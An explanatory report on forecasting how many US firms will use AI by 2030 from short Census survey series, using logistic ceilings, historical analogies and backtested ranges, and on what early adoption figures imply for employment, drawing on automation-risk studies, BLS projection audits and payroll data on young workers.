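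In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Allen found that use also closely matched plans in the first half of 2025, when about 9% had planned to use AI.

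On average, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper. Highfill and Samuels work at the bureau. In the early years, when about 5% of firms used AI, an error of 2 points was 40% of actual use. Accuracy also varied greatly between industries. In late 2025, firms in professional services and finance, two of the heaviest users of AI, still underestimated how much their use would grow.

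The recent record is probably better because some firms that expect to use AI within six months have already bought it or begun a trial, which a curve fitted to past adoption cannot take into account. Highfill and Samuels suggest that businesses may also be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but want a longer series before treating the improvement as established.

Longer-term forecasts have not yet been tested in the same way. In the executive survey, 69% of firms already used AI, and 75% of executives expected their firms to use it at some point in the next three years. That forecast can be checked around the start of 2029.

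## How should AI adoption be forecast from a few years of data?

The AI figures available so far can't show where adoption will level off. Forecasters can still do better than extending a line if they estimate that ceiling from other evidence, borrow growth patterns from older technologies, and give a range wide enough to reflect the errors in past forecasts. Reasonable assumptions put the share of US firms that will report using AI in October 2030 at about 40% to 70%, and most of that spread comes from the choice of ceiling.

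### A forecast for October 2030

The example uses the Census Bureau's question about AI in any business function. In Kent Applied's list of the Bureau's readings, 17.3% of firms used AI in the two weeks to November 16, 2025, and 24.6% did in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, the last reading before the question was changed to refer to "Super Intelligence". The list matches a May 2026 Census Bureau article, which gives 19.8% for the survey that closed on May 3. Kent Applied dates that reading April 19, the last day the question covered.

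The two readings are 322 days apart, or 0.88 of a year. Extending them by four years takes a few lines of arithmetic:

- Constant gain: the share rose by 7.3 points, and 7.3 / 0.88 is 8.3 points a year. Four more years give 24.6 + 4 × 8.3 = 58%.
- Constant percentage growth: the share multiplied by 1.42 in 0.88 of a year, which is 1.49 over a full year. Four more years give 24.6 × 1.49^4 = 121%, which is impossible.
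- Logistic curve with a ceiling L: the quantity x = ln(Y / (L - Y)) rises in a straight line with slope k. With L at 40%, x goes from -0.27 to 0.47, so k is 0.74 / 0.88 = 0.84 a year. Four years later x is 0.47 + 4 × 0.84 = 3.83, and Y = 40 / (1 + exp(-3.83)) = 39%.
- The same steps with L at 100% take x from -1.56 to -1.12, so k is 0.50. Four years later x is 0.90, and Y is 71%.

| Path from the October 2026 reading | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
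|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain every year | 32.9% | 41% | 58% |
| Same percentage growth every year | 36.7% | 55% | 121% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 40% | 31.5% | 36% | 39% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 60% | 33.7% | 42% | 53% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 80% | 34.6% | 45% | 63% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 35.1% | 47% | 71% |

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. With a ceiling of 100%, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve that Wagenvoort's team preferred gives 67% for 2030, and a Gompertz curve gives 60%.

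The choice of readings matters about as much. Extending the pace of the first 22 weeks forward from October 2026 gives 48% for 2030, and extending the faster pace of the next 24 weeks gives 66%.

Fitting a logistic curve to all 24 readings doesn't determine the ceiling. The four six-survey averages, which even out differences between panels, are 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%, so the share grew by 5.8%, then 9.9%, then 12.1%. On a logistic curve, percentage growth can only fall, so a program searching for the best fit would raise the ceiling to whatever limit its user had set. The acceleration is evidence about 2026, but not about where growth will stop.

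### Keep to one definition

Joining figures from different questions creates growth that never happened. If a forecaster ignored the change of wording in November 2025 and treated the rise from 3.7% in September 2023 to 24.6% in October 2026 as one series, adding the same number of percentage points each year would give about 52% for 2030, which looks sensible. But the apparent growth rate would be almost 90% a year, compared with 49% under the new wording alone, and continuing at that rate would give about 300% of firms.

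Official series from different bodies can differ just as much. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates yearly growth of 27% for a European Union series on AI use by firms and 52% for a shorter OECD series. Over five years, adoption would grow 3.3-fold at the lower rate and 8.2-fold at the higher one. The paper warns against merging such sources into one index because each defines adoption differently.

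Dropping the older points leaves less than a year of readings for the AI example, too few to show whether growth speeds up every spring or slows in recessions. The older series is still useful as separate evidence. Its growth sped up in 2024, so the acceleration of 2026 has at least one precedent. A small change of wording may not justify a break in the series at all. The "Super Intelligence" rewording seems to have moved the national figure by half a point at most, and a forecaster could keep those readings and note the change.

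### Take the ceiling from outside the series

A roughly correct ceiling from another source removes much of the error in an early forecast, as Baek and colleagues' flu forecasts showed.

For the Census series, 100% is the upper limit by definition. Several facts bear on how far below it the share might stop.

In Willison's chart, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees, and both shares were still rising. A national ceiling of 40% would mean that the typical small firm stops where large firms already are. According to the Census Bureau, the share in spring 2026 was 39.7% in the information industry and about 14% in retail. A 40% ceiling would therefore leave the average American business at about the level that publishers, software firms and telecommunications companies had reached by then.

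Measures with looser definitions give higher adoption rates. The St. Louis Fed reported that more than half of businesses had paid for an AI product as of September 2026, based on data from Ramp's customers, who are probably keener on software than most firms. American executives put the share at 78% when they could count any of seven technologies. Neither figure can be used directly as the ceiling for the Census question, but they make it hard to argue that something stops most businesses from using AI at all.

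On this evidence a 40% ceiling looks too low, although some small firms, such as a two-person roofing crew, may have little reason to use AI in any given two weeks. Ceilings of 60% to 100% give adoption forecasts of 53% to 71% for October 2030. Publishing the three or four paths with their ceilings lets readers see how the forecast depends on the ceiling and substitute their own.

### Start from what past technologies did

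A forecaster can also treat the ceiling as uncertain and use the data to update the probability of each possible ceiling. Wagenvoort's team did this with the Bayesian method in its backtest of 120 technologies. A small example for AI shows the steps.

If the four logistic curves in the table each start with a probability of 25%, their average forecast for October 2030 is 57%. The curve with a 40% ceiling predicts 31.5% for October 2027. If the actual reading is 35%, and readings typically miss the true path by about one point, a 3.5-point miss would be very rare, so that curve's probability falls to about 0.1%. The probabilities become 18% for the 60% ceiling, 39% for the 80% ceiling and 42% for the 100% ceiling, so one year of data nearly eliminates the lowest ceiling but barely separates the highest two.

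Forecasters can base their starting odds on history instead of guesswork, and the growth rates of past technologies are easier to apply to AI than their ceilings. The table applies the logistic growth rates (k) of three technologies described earlier to AI, starting from the October 2026 reading and assuming a ceiling of 100% in each case.

| Technology that supplies the speed | Years | k | AI share in October 2030 |
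|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 1899–1929 | 0.18 | 40% |
| US internet users | 1990–2004 | 0.53 | 73% |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1935–1940 | 0.99 | 94% |

With this ceiling, AI's rate (k) is 0.50, close to the internet's. The comparison also gives a reason to doubt low ceilings, because a lower ceiling requires a faster spread. With a 40% ceiling, AI's k is 0.84, much higher than the internet's. Adoption has sometimes spread that fast, as in Iowa, but this is less common.

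A forecast based on a single comparison depends heavily on the technology chosen. Comparing AI to electricity supports a forecast of 40%, while comparing it to a better seed supports 94%. The estimated speed of a single technology also depends on the ceiling assumed for it. The internet's k of 0.53 assumes a ceiling of 66%, which was probably too low, and a ceiling of 90% cuts k to 0.40 and the AI forecast to 62%. The remedy is to use the whole spread of past speeds, as Wagenvoort's team did, and to choose the set of technologies before seeing the forecast it produces.

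The team's prior on the ceiling needs changing before it is applied to a share. It gives more weight to ceilings many times the latest reading, which suits a young technology measured in kilowatt-hours. But a share cannot exceed 100%, so the ceiling for the Census series can be at most 4.1 times the latest reading.

*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) provides separate evidence that borrowing from other series helps. It forecast the number of research papers in more than 170 technical fields using fitted S-curves, a neural network trained on all the fields together, and ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent changes. S-curves and ARIMA were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curves' percentage errors were about a hundred times larger. The network's average error was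 13.5% lower than the next best method's, and 18% lower for emerging technologies. The study counted papers rather than adopters, and the gain was modest, but it was largest where the individual histories were shortest.

### Correct the bias by simulation

Fitted ceilings are often too low in a regular way, and Wagenvoort tried to exploit the regularity. In the simulations, the growth rate and the size of the random errors were much easier to estimate from early data than the ceiling was. Wagenvoort's correction uses them to work out how wrong the ceiling is likely to be:

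1. Fit a logistic curve to the real series, and note the growth rate, the noise and how far ahead the curve places the inflection point.
2. Generate many artificial series with the same growth rate and noise and a known ceiling, and cut them off at many different stages.
3. Fit each artificial series in the same way, and record what fraction of the true ceiling the fit finds on average at each stage.
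4. Find the stage at which the artificial fits place the inflection point as far ahead as the real fit did. Divide the real estimate of the ceiling by that stage's fraction, then refit the growth rate and timing.

If a curve fitted to the real data gives a ceiling of 10 million users, and fits to artificial series at the same stage of adoption give only 40% of the true ceilings, the corrected ceiling is 25 million. The artificial series can have any ceiling, because under Wagenvoort's assumptions the percentage bias depends only on how far adoption has progressed.

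In 1,000 simulated series cut off at 5% of the ceiling, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4 to about 1 times the true ceiling. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times the true ceiling before the correction and from 0.6 to 1.25 after it. The typical corrected estimate is about right, but any single one can still be far off. If the true ceiling were 80% of firms, a quarter of the corrected estimates would be below 48% and another quarter would be at 100% or more.

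Wagenvoort also suggests that the bias partly explains Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A curve fitted to early data tends to make the same errors, predicting slightly too much growth at first and a ceiling that is far too low.

The correction fails under conditions that are common in real adoption data. With random errors of roughly 20% and only 20 readings, the estimates of growth and noise are biased, so the artificial series follow the wrong process. Errors that large can leave some bias even with 50 readings. The method worked at that noise level when Wagenvoort supplied the true growth rate and noise, so the problem lies in estimating them.

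The correction can also fail when errors stay the same size at every level of adoption instead of growing with it, because producing suitable artificial series would then require knowing the true ceiling in advance. Fits to such data occasionally give enormous ceilings, which distort the average used for the correction. When a fit reaches the upper or lower limit set for the ceiling, the procedure can push the estimate away from the truth.

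Wagenvoort's applications fit these conditions poorly. For electric cars, the method used 15 yearly readings with errors of around 40% and projected that their share of new car sales would rise from about 20% in 2024 to about 70% in 2030. For solar power, it used 50 readings with even larger errors and projected that capacity in 2030 would be almost five times the 2024 level. Wagenvoort presents both as illustrations and leaves a systematic test on technologies with known ceilings to future work. The evidence for the correction therefore comes from artificial data that satisfy its assumptions.

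The correction wouldn't help with the Census series as it stood in late 2026. The growth rate had been rising, so the fitted ceiling would sit at its upper limit, a case in which the method can make forecasts worse. The series also had only 24 readings with the same question wording. The correction could become useful once growth has visibly slowed, if the errors turn out to be small.

### Widen the range until past forecasts would have fitted it

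Wagenvoort and colleagues widened their intervals after checking them against past outcomes, because a range from one fitted curve leaves out the chance that the curve is wrong. Any forecaster can do the same by applying the method to past technologies, using only data up to a similar stage of adoption, and counting how often the outcome fell inside the interval. The forecaster can then widen the intervals until an 80% range contains about 80% of the outcomes.

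If the ceiling is 100%, AI has reached about a quarter of it. In the backtest, forecasts made at that stage were typically off by a factor of 1.75, and about half missed by more. Applying that factor to the 71% forecast for 2030 gives a rough range from 41% to beyond 100%. The range is crude because adoption cannot exceed 100% and because the backtest averaged errors over the whole remaining rise in adoption, not over four years. Even so, quoting 71% as a single figure would imply far more precision than such methods have shown.

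Even a stretched interval leaves out the chance that AI use falls, because the 120 technologies used to tune it all succeeded. That chance looks smaller for a technology that 25% of firms use, with adoption accelerating, than for one that 2% use, but it can't be estimated from the backtest.

### Say in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster who decides afterwards what counts as a surprise can explain away almost any reading. The paths in the first table allow firm commitments for October 2027:

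- A reading of about 31% or 32% would favour the 40% ceiling.
- A reading between 33.5% and 35.5% would all but rule that ceiling out and leave the other three in play.
- A reading above 37% would mean that growth was still speeding up. No logistic curve allows that, so the forecaster should abandon the four curves instead of choosing the highest.

These bands need some margin for error because readings commonly vary by a point by chance, so averages over six surveys are safer to compare than single readings. The paths with ceilings of 80% and 100% are only half a point apart in October 2027 and two points apart in 2028, and they don't differ by four points until October 2029. Before then, the data can't reliably show whether AI will reach 80% of firms or all of them.

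Simple methods forecast the next year or so better than they forecast the long run, and a good short-range forecast makes surprises easier to spot. In *Forecasting with limited data*, Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2010) forecast the worldwide spread of broadband and mobile phones one year ahead. They used ARIMA to predict the next two half-yearly readings, added those predictions to the data, and fitted a logistic curve to the result. With 16 readings of broadband, the logistic alone missed by an average of 5.5%, ARIMA by 1.0% and the combination by 0.6%. The combination was also the most accurate at every later starting point and for mobile phones. They caution that ARIMA needs at least 16 to 20 readings. Their 16 broadband readings covered eight years, whereas the 24 Census readings of AI adoption cover less than one, so having enough readings doesn't by itself justify forecasting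 AI adoption a year ahead. Their test was also an easy one, because both technologies were spreading smoothly.

Firms' own plans are another check on forecasts for the next six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 22% of firms surveyed in late 2025 and January 2026 expected to use AI within six months. Actual use from May to July 2026 was slightly lower, at 19.5% to 21.8%. According to the Census Bureau's figures, the share expecting to use AI never exceeded 23% between December and early May, but 24.6% were using it by early October. Neither miss was large, and together they suggest that plans are a useful guide to the level of adoption but a weak guide to its acceleration.

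### Are past technologies a fair guide?

One reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies is that household products launched after the Second World War took off much sooner than those launched before it. Another is that chatbots need no new wiring or equipment, since they run on computers and phones that people already own.

The best-known direct comparison of generative AI's spread with that of earlier technologies is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Bick, Blandin and Deming, three economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey. The paper counts from each technology's first mass-market launch, and found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. By August 2025 the figure was 54.6%, which Quality Digest described as far ahead of personal computers and the early commercial internet three years after launch.

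The comparison of AI with the PC and the internet is weaker support for a fast forecast than its frequent repetition suggests. Anthropic cites Bick and colleagues for it, and Quality Digest's numbers come from the same team's survey, so the two are not independent. Counting from launch also makes adoption look faster for technologies that launch late in their development. Firms used machine learning long before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the Census question covers that use too.

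In the year to August 2025, generative AI use outside work rose from 36.0% to 48.7% of adults, while use at work rose from 33.3% to 37.4%. A forecast of adoption by firms should draw on the slower-growing work series. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports both series from a quarterly tracker, so forecasters can follow the gap.

Falling prices are a second reason to expect fast adoption. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Few past technologies came close to that, so growth rates borrowed from them might be too low. But price may not be holding most firms back. The median business in Ramp's data that pays for AI spends $12 per employee a month, and a lower price would matter little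 to a firm that sees no use for AI. Cheaper models probably do more to increase how heavily firms use AI than how many adopt it, because they make it affordable to run models for hours on a task.

Product improvements are a deeper problem for forecasts because they can change the ceiling on adoption. Suppose adoption of today's AI would level off at 60% of firms, but better systems raise that ceiling to 100% from October 2028. With the growth rate unchanged, the share in October 2030 would be 71% instead of 53%. Data from before 2028 could not reveal the change. The historical technologies also improved, and their final ceilings include those improvements, but early figures become outdated sooner for a technology that improves as quickly as AI.

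Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the case for a slower path in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Factory electrification fits this argument well, since electric motors spread decades before owners rebuilt their factories around them.

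Recent survey data fit it too, since workers use AI in most occupations but it is standard practice for few tasks. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations and over 40% of job tasks have at least a fifth of workers using AI. Only 40% of occupations and fewer than 3% of tasks have at least half of workers using it.

Much of this dispute disappears once forecasters specify which series they are forecasting. A firm can truthfully answer yes to the Census question after one employee drafts a sales letter with a chatbot, which requires no reorganization. For that count, it is defensible to assume growth as fast as the internet's and a ceiling well above 60%. The share of work done with AI depends on managers redesigning jobs, checking the output and retraining staff, so the slower precedents deserve more weight there. Forecasters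 can still disagree about whether AI systems will soon be able to do much of that redesign themselves, which can't be determined from past adoption figures.

### What experts expect

Expert forecasts address depth of use more directly than the Census series does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected predictions from 339 specialists in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. Manifold's page on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, gives the panel's figures for earlier years as 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027.

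That path is close to a mild S-curve, growing 41% a year for the first two years and 31% a year for the next three. Extending the first two years to 2030 would give 14% if the yearly gain in percentage points stayed constant and 23% if the growth rate did. The experts' forecast falls between these two naive projections.

In January and February 2026, Americans spent 5.2% of their work hours using AI, and 43% of workers used it on the job, according to St. Louis Fed figures reported by TechInformed. If the panel's 4% applies to mid-2025 and its 8% to mid-2027, steady growth would have given about 4.9% by then. Adoption was slightly ahead of that path, but a change in the survey's method could produce a larger gap. A single reading this early is also compatible with either 10% or 30% in 2030.

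The median doesn't show how unsure forecasters are. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 44% chance to a share below 20% in 2030 and a 20% chance to "Other". "Other" can only mean a share above 50%, because the listed ranges cover everything up to that level. A small play-money market is weak evidence about the true odds, but its spread is closer to what the backtests would justify than a single figure of 18%.

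The audits of past predictions give no strong reason to prefer experts to a careful range of curves, but experts can take account of things that no curve contains, such as a model released last month. The panel has already done this, raising its expectations of AI's impact by 2040 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The 18% forecast predates that revision, so the same experts would probably give a higher number now.

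## Can early adoption figures forecast what happens to jobs?

Adoption figures can't forecast employment on their own. Several things have to happen between a firm's first use of a technology and a change in the number of jobs, and a forecaster can get each of them wrong. Past forecasts of automation were better at identifying which occupations would do badly than at predicting how many jobs would disappear. So far, almost all firms that use AI report no effect on their total employment, although payroll data show young workers falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI.

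### The steps between adoption and employment

To predict how many people a new tool will leave without work, a forecaster needs five numbers. The middle column of the table gives an invented estimate of each.

| What the forecaster has to estimate | True value 1.5 times lower | Estimate | True value 1.5 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers whose firms use the tool | 33% | 50% | 75% |
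| Share of those firms' work in which people use it | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of that work the tool does in place of a person | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Share of the saved work that extra sales don't bring back | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of displaced workers who don't find other jobs | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| **All five multiplied: share of workers left without work** | **0.04%** | **0.3%** | **2.3%** |

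In a workforce of 160 million, the estimate comes to 480,000 people. It would be 3.6 million if every true value were 1.5 times higher, and 63,000 if every one were lower by the same factor. A factor of 1.5 is a modest error for any one of these numbers, but together, errors of that size in the same direction put the forecast off by a factor of 7.6.

The five errors won't usually all be in the same direction. If they are independent and each is typically a factor of 1.5, the combined error is typically a factor of about 2.5. Knowing the adoption figure exactly would reduce this only to 2.25, because the forecaster would still have to estimate the other four numbers.

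For AI, even the adoption figure is uncertain, since surveys in late 2025 put it anywhere from 18% to 78%. There is less information about what follows adoption. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 55% of workers used AI on the job, and about a third of those workers said it shortened their work by one to two hours. The figures don't show whether their employers needed fewer people as a result.

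The sales step can also turn a forecast fall in hours worked into a rise. Suppose AI lets a firm produce the same output with 10% fewer hours of work, and the firm cuts its prices. If sales then grow by 5%, the firm needs 5.5% fewer hours than before. If they grow by 15%, it needs 3.5% more.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They had machine-learning researchers judge whether each of 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations. They estimated what machines might be able to do, but not whether firms would buy them, what would happen to sales or where the workers would go.

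Other researchers got much lower figures for the same step. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* argues that Frey and Osborne's method probably overstates the risk, because it treats whole occupations as automatable when many include tasks that are hard to automate. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) looked at the tasks within each job instead. They put 14% of jobs at high risk across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and 10% in the United States, according to Hyee. Counting tasks instead of occupations cut the American figure by almost four-fifths.

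Alexandre Georgieff and Laura Milanez then compared those risk scores with what happened to employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarizes the results. Employment grew in nearly every country. It grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the other half. The few occupations that shrank were all high-risk, and a group of clerical support workers shrank most, by 13.5%.

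The automation risk scores gave a useful ranking of occupations, with some large errors. Food preparation assistants had the highest score, with half of their jobs at high risk, but their employment grew faster than that of any other occupation except computing professionals. Countries whose jobs were at higher risk overall didn't have slower job growth. The OECD suggests that automation may have made their firms more productive, which lowered prices and raised demand.

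This was a weak test. The recovery from the financial crisis raised employment in most of these countries, and the scores were published in 2018, after most of the period had passed. The scores are also the OECD's estimates of risk, so they can't confirm or refute the 47% figure.

Michael Handel, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency that counts US jobs, checked the American claims more directly in a 2022 article for the agency. He treated the 47% as a forecast that jobs would fall by that much in 20 years, which is stricter than a claim about risk. An occupation would have to shrink by about 25% every decade to fall that far. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of the jobs, shrank that fast.

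Handel also collected 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat. The table compares BLS's projections for some of them with what happened.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | -11% | -51% |
| Computer programmers | -3% | -41% |
| Reporters and news analysts | -6% | -28% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | +8% | -21% |
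| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| All the threatened occupations together | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projection for the whole group was almost exactly right because large errors cancelled out. Programming was projected to lose 12,300 jobs over the decade from 2008, but it lost 176,400. This was before the current generation of language models, so the growth in jobs for translators is weak evidence about their prospects now.

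### Do official projections beat a simple trend?

BLS projects employment ten years ahead for every occupation and industry, and later checks how accurate the projections were. The table combines BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* and *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 with its evaluations of earlier periods. The last two columns compare its projection of total jobs outside farming with a straight line fitted to the previous ten years.

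| Period | Occupations: direction right | Projected growth | Actual growth | Total jobs: BLS error | Total jobs: trend error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 78% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 2% | 1% |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 6% | 13% |

BLS did much better than the trend in the two later periods, mainly because the trend lines were based on the wrong years. The line for 2014–24 used data from 2004 to 2014, which included a deep recession. It extended the slump in building work and projected 3.5 million construction jobs for 2024. The actual number was 8.2 million. BLS, which assumes that the economy will return to full employment, projected 6.9 million. That assumption made its projection less accurate for 2008–18, because the recovery was unusually slow, and BLS reports that the trend line came closer in that period.

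BLS predicted the direction of employment change correctly 86% of the time, but a forecaster who predicted growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time, because 18 of the 22 large occupational groups grew between 2014 and 2024. BLS has had more trouble predicting which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole. A coin toss would be right half the time, and BLS reports that it was right 52% of the time for 2008–18 and 67% for 2012–22.

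BLS compares its projections for individual occupations with a model in which every occupation keeps its current share of all jobs. In the three periods, BLS's total error in those shares was only 4% to 7% smaller than the model's. Most of what BLS adds therefore comes from its forecast of the whole economy, and relatively little comes from predicting shifts between occupations, where the effects of a new technology would appear.

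*Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) reports similar results for an earlier set of projections. It compares BLS's 1988 projections for 2000 with a projection that repeated the growth of 1976–88. BLS was much more accurate for broad occupational groups, with an average error of 5.9% against 13.8%. But across 174 industries, the two methods ranked growth rates equally well, and the simple extrapolation identified 13 of the 20 fastest-growing industries while BLS identified 12. Of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest, only six were among the fastest-growing. Some of the errors arose because BLS expected automation that never arrived, so many occupations ended up with more workers than it had projected.

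BLS warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. It adjusts its projections for AI conservatively, and only where it finds convincing evidence. For 2024–34, it projects that office and administrative support jobs will fall by 3.9%, or about 762,000. That would be a small percentage decline next to those of telemarketers or programmers in the table above.

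### Telephone operators

Machines sometimes eliminate most of the jobs in an occupation. In the early 1900s, telephone operators connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed dial equipment city by city that let callers connect themselves, until it covered over half of the US network.

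Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured the effects of these changes by comparing cities of up to 100,000 people that switched to dial with similar cities that hadn't yet done so. In the cities that switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Operators had made up about 2% of jobs for young women, but turnover was high, so Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the loss of these jobs may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of some age groups.

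Most of the harm fell on existing operators. Using census records linked over time, Feigenbaum and Gross found that a switch to dial made them 8 to 9 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, and 12 to 14 points less likely if they were 26 or older. Displaced operators were also more likely to have left the workforce or to hold lower-paid jobs. A government survey at the time followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 worked for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, but many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

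Young women who came of working age later did much better. Their employment rate didn't fall, because growth in other work, especially secretarial jobs and food service, made up for the lost operator jobs. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone calls explain little of this growth. The job losses tended to outweigh the new work where demand was weak, as in cities hit hard by the Depression.

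Someone in 1920 who knew exactly when AT&T would install dial equipment could have forecast the number of telephone operators accurately, but would probably have wrongly forecast a fall in young women's employment. Dial equipment is also an unusually easy case, because each installation replaced nearly the whole job at once, which rarely happens when a firm starts using a chatbot.

Other evidence shows smaller losses for displaced workers. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* follows Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013 and estimates that those in declining occupations lost, on average, no more than about 2% to 5% of their earnings over the period. Wages in Sweden were rising for every group of workers at the time, which probably limited the losses.

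### What firms say AI has done to their workforce

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok gives the answers.

| Winter | Employment increased | Employment decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| 2025–26 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok reads these as percentages of firms that use AI. If that is right, the number of firms affected grew even though the percentages were stable. About 5% of all firms used AI in the first winter and about 18% in the second, so the share of all firms that had cut jobs because of AI rose from about 0.13% to 0.36%, and the share that had added jobs rose from about 0.14% to 0.41%. Part of both increases comes from the Bureau's broader definition of AI use.

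The answers also count firms, not jobs, so a company that lays off 5,000 people counts the same as a shop that decides not to replace an assistant. Tabarrok reports that weighting the answers by firm size makes almost no difference, which suggests that the unweighted figures weren't missing widespread cuts at large companies.

The same survey gives real figures for one step in the invented example. Among firms using AI, 44% said it had supplemented work an employee already did, 10% said it had done a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it had done a task nobody had been doing. Within the 10%, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Multiplying 10% by 7.1% and by the adoption rate puts firms reporting this at about 0.14% of all firms, roughly one in 700.

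*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census Bureau's analysis of the 2025–26 answers, found that firms using AI in more business functions and investing more in their operations to use it were more likely to report job cuts. It found no such link for workers' use of AI in their own tasks after accounting for those two factors. The number of functions in which firms use AI may therefore predict future job losses better than the adoption rate. The finding is a correlation, though, and firms that were already reorganizing may have both adopted AI widely and cut staff.

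Executives expect the effects to grow. In Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey, about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity so far. Over the next three years, executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4%, output to rise by 0.8%, and employment to fall by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Employees, surveyed only in the United States, expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

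If the executives had extended their past experience, they would have forecast almost no effect, so they are predicting a break in the trend. They know their own plans, and firms have recently forecast their own AI use fairly well, but their record of predicting AI's effects is weaker. TechInformed reports that Highfill and Samuels found no consistent match between the reasons early adopters gave for using AI and what later happened in their industries.

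### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others since generative AI came into wide use. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations showed no such decline.

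In August 2026, with data up to June, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19% and said it had widened steadily. They still found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

A gap of 19% measures how far employment of young people in exposed occupations fell behind employment of young people in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if exposed jobs shrank by 11% while the others grew by 10%, or if exposed jobs didn't shrink at all and the others grew by 23%.

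The two estimates are also a very short series. The gap would reach 49% by mid-2031 if it grew by another 6 points every year, but an impossible 127% if it kept growing at the same yearly percentage rate. The estimates may also measure slightly different things, since the first accounted for changes at individual firms and the second is summarized as a comparison of exposed workers with their peers.

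Critics challenged the study as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2026). One problem is that its firm-level controls account for a fall in a firm's sales, but not for a slump in one kind of job across many firms. If companies hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped, the data would show a similar pattern even if AI had no effect.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for the pattern in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It estimated how often people aged 22 to 25 moved from not working into the most exposed jobs, compared with people aged 30 to 49. The change was 0.03 percentage points, on a rate of about 2.7% a month. But the survey is too small to settle the question for a group this narrow. The standard error was 0.4 points, so the result would also fit a rise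 or fall of a quarter in the rate.

### Small effects or late ones?

Flat early figures may mean that AI has little effect on the number of jobs. Adoption more than tripled between the two winters of the Census survey, partly because the wording changed, while the share of AI users reporting job cuts fell. Slightly more firms added jobs than cut them. Earlier warnings also proved too pessimistic. Employment grew in most occupations that the OECD rated as high-risk, and BLS's 1988 projections overestimated automation.

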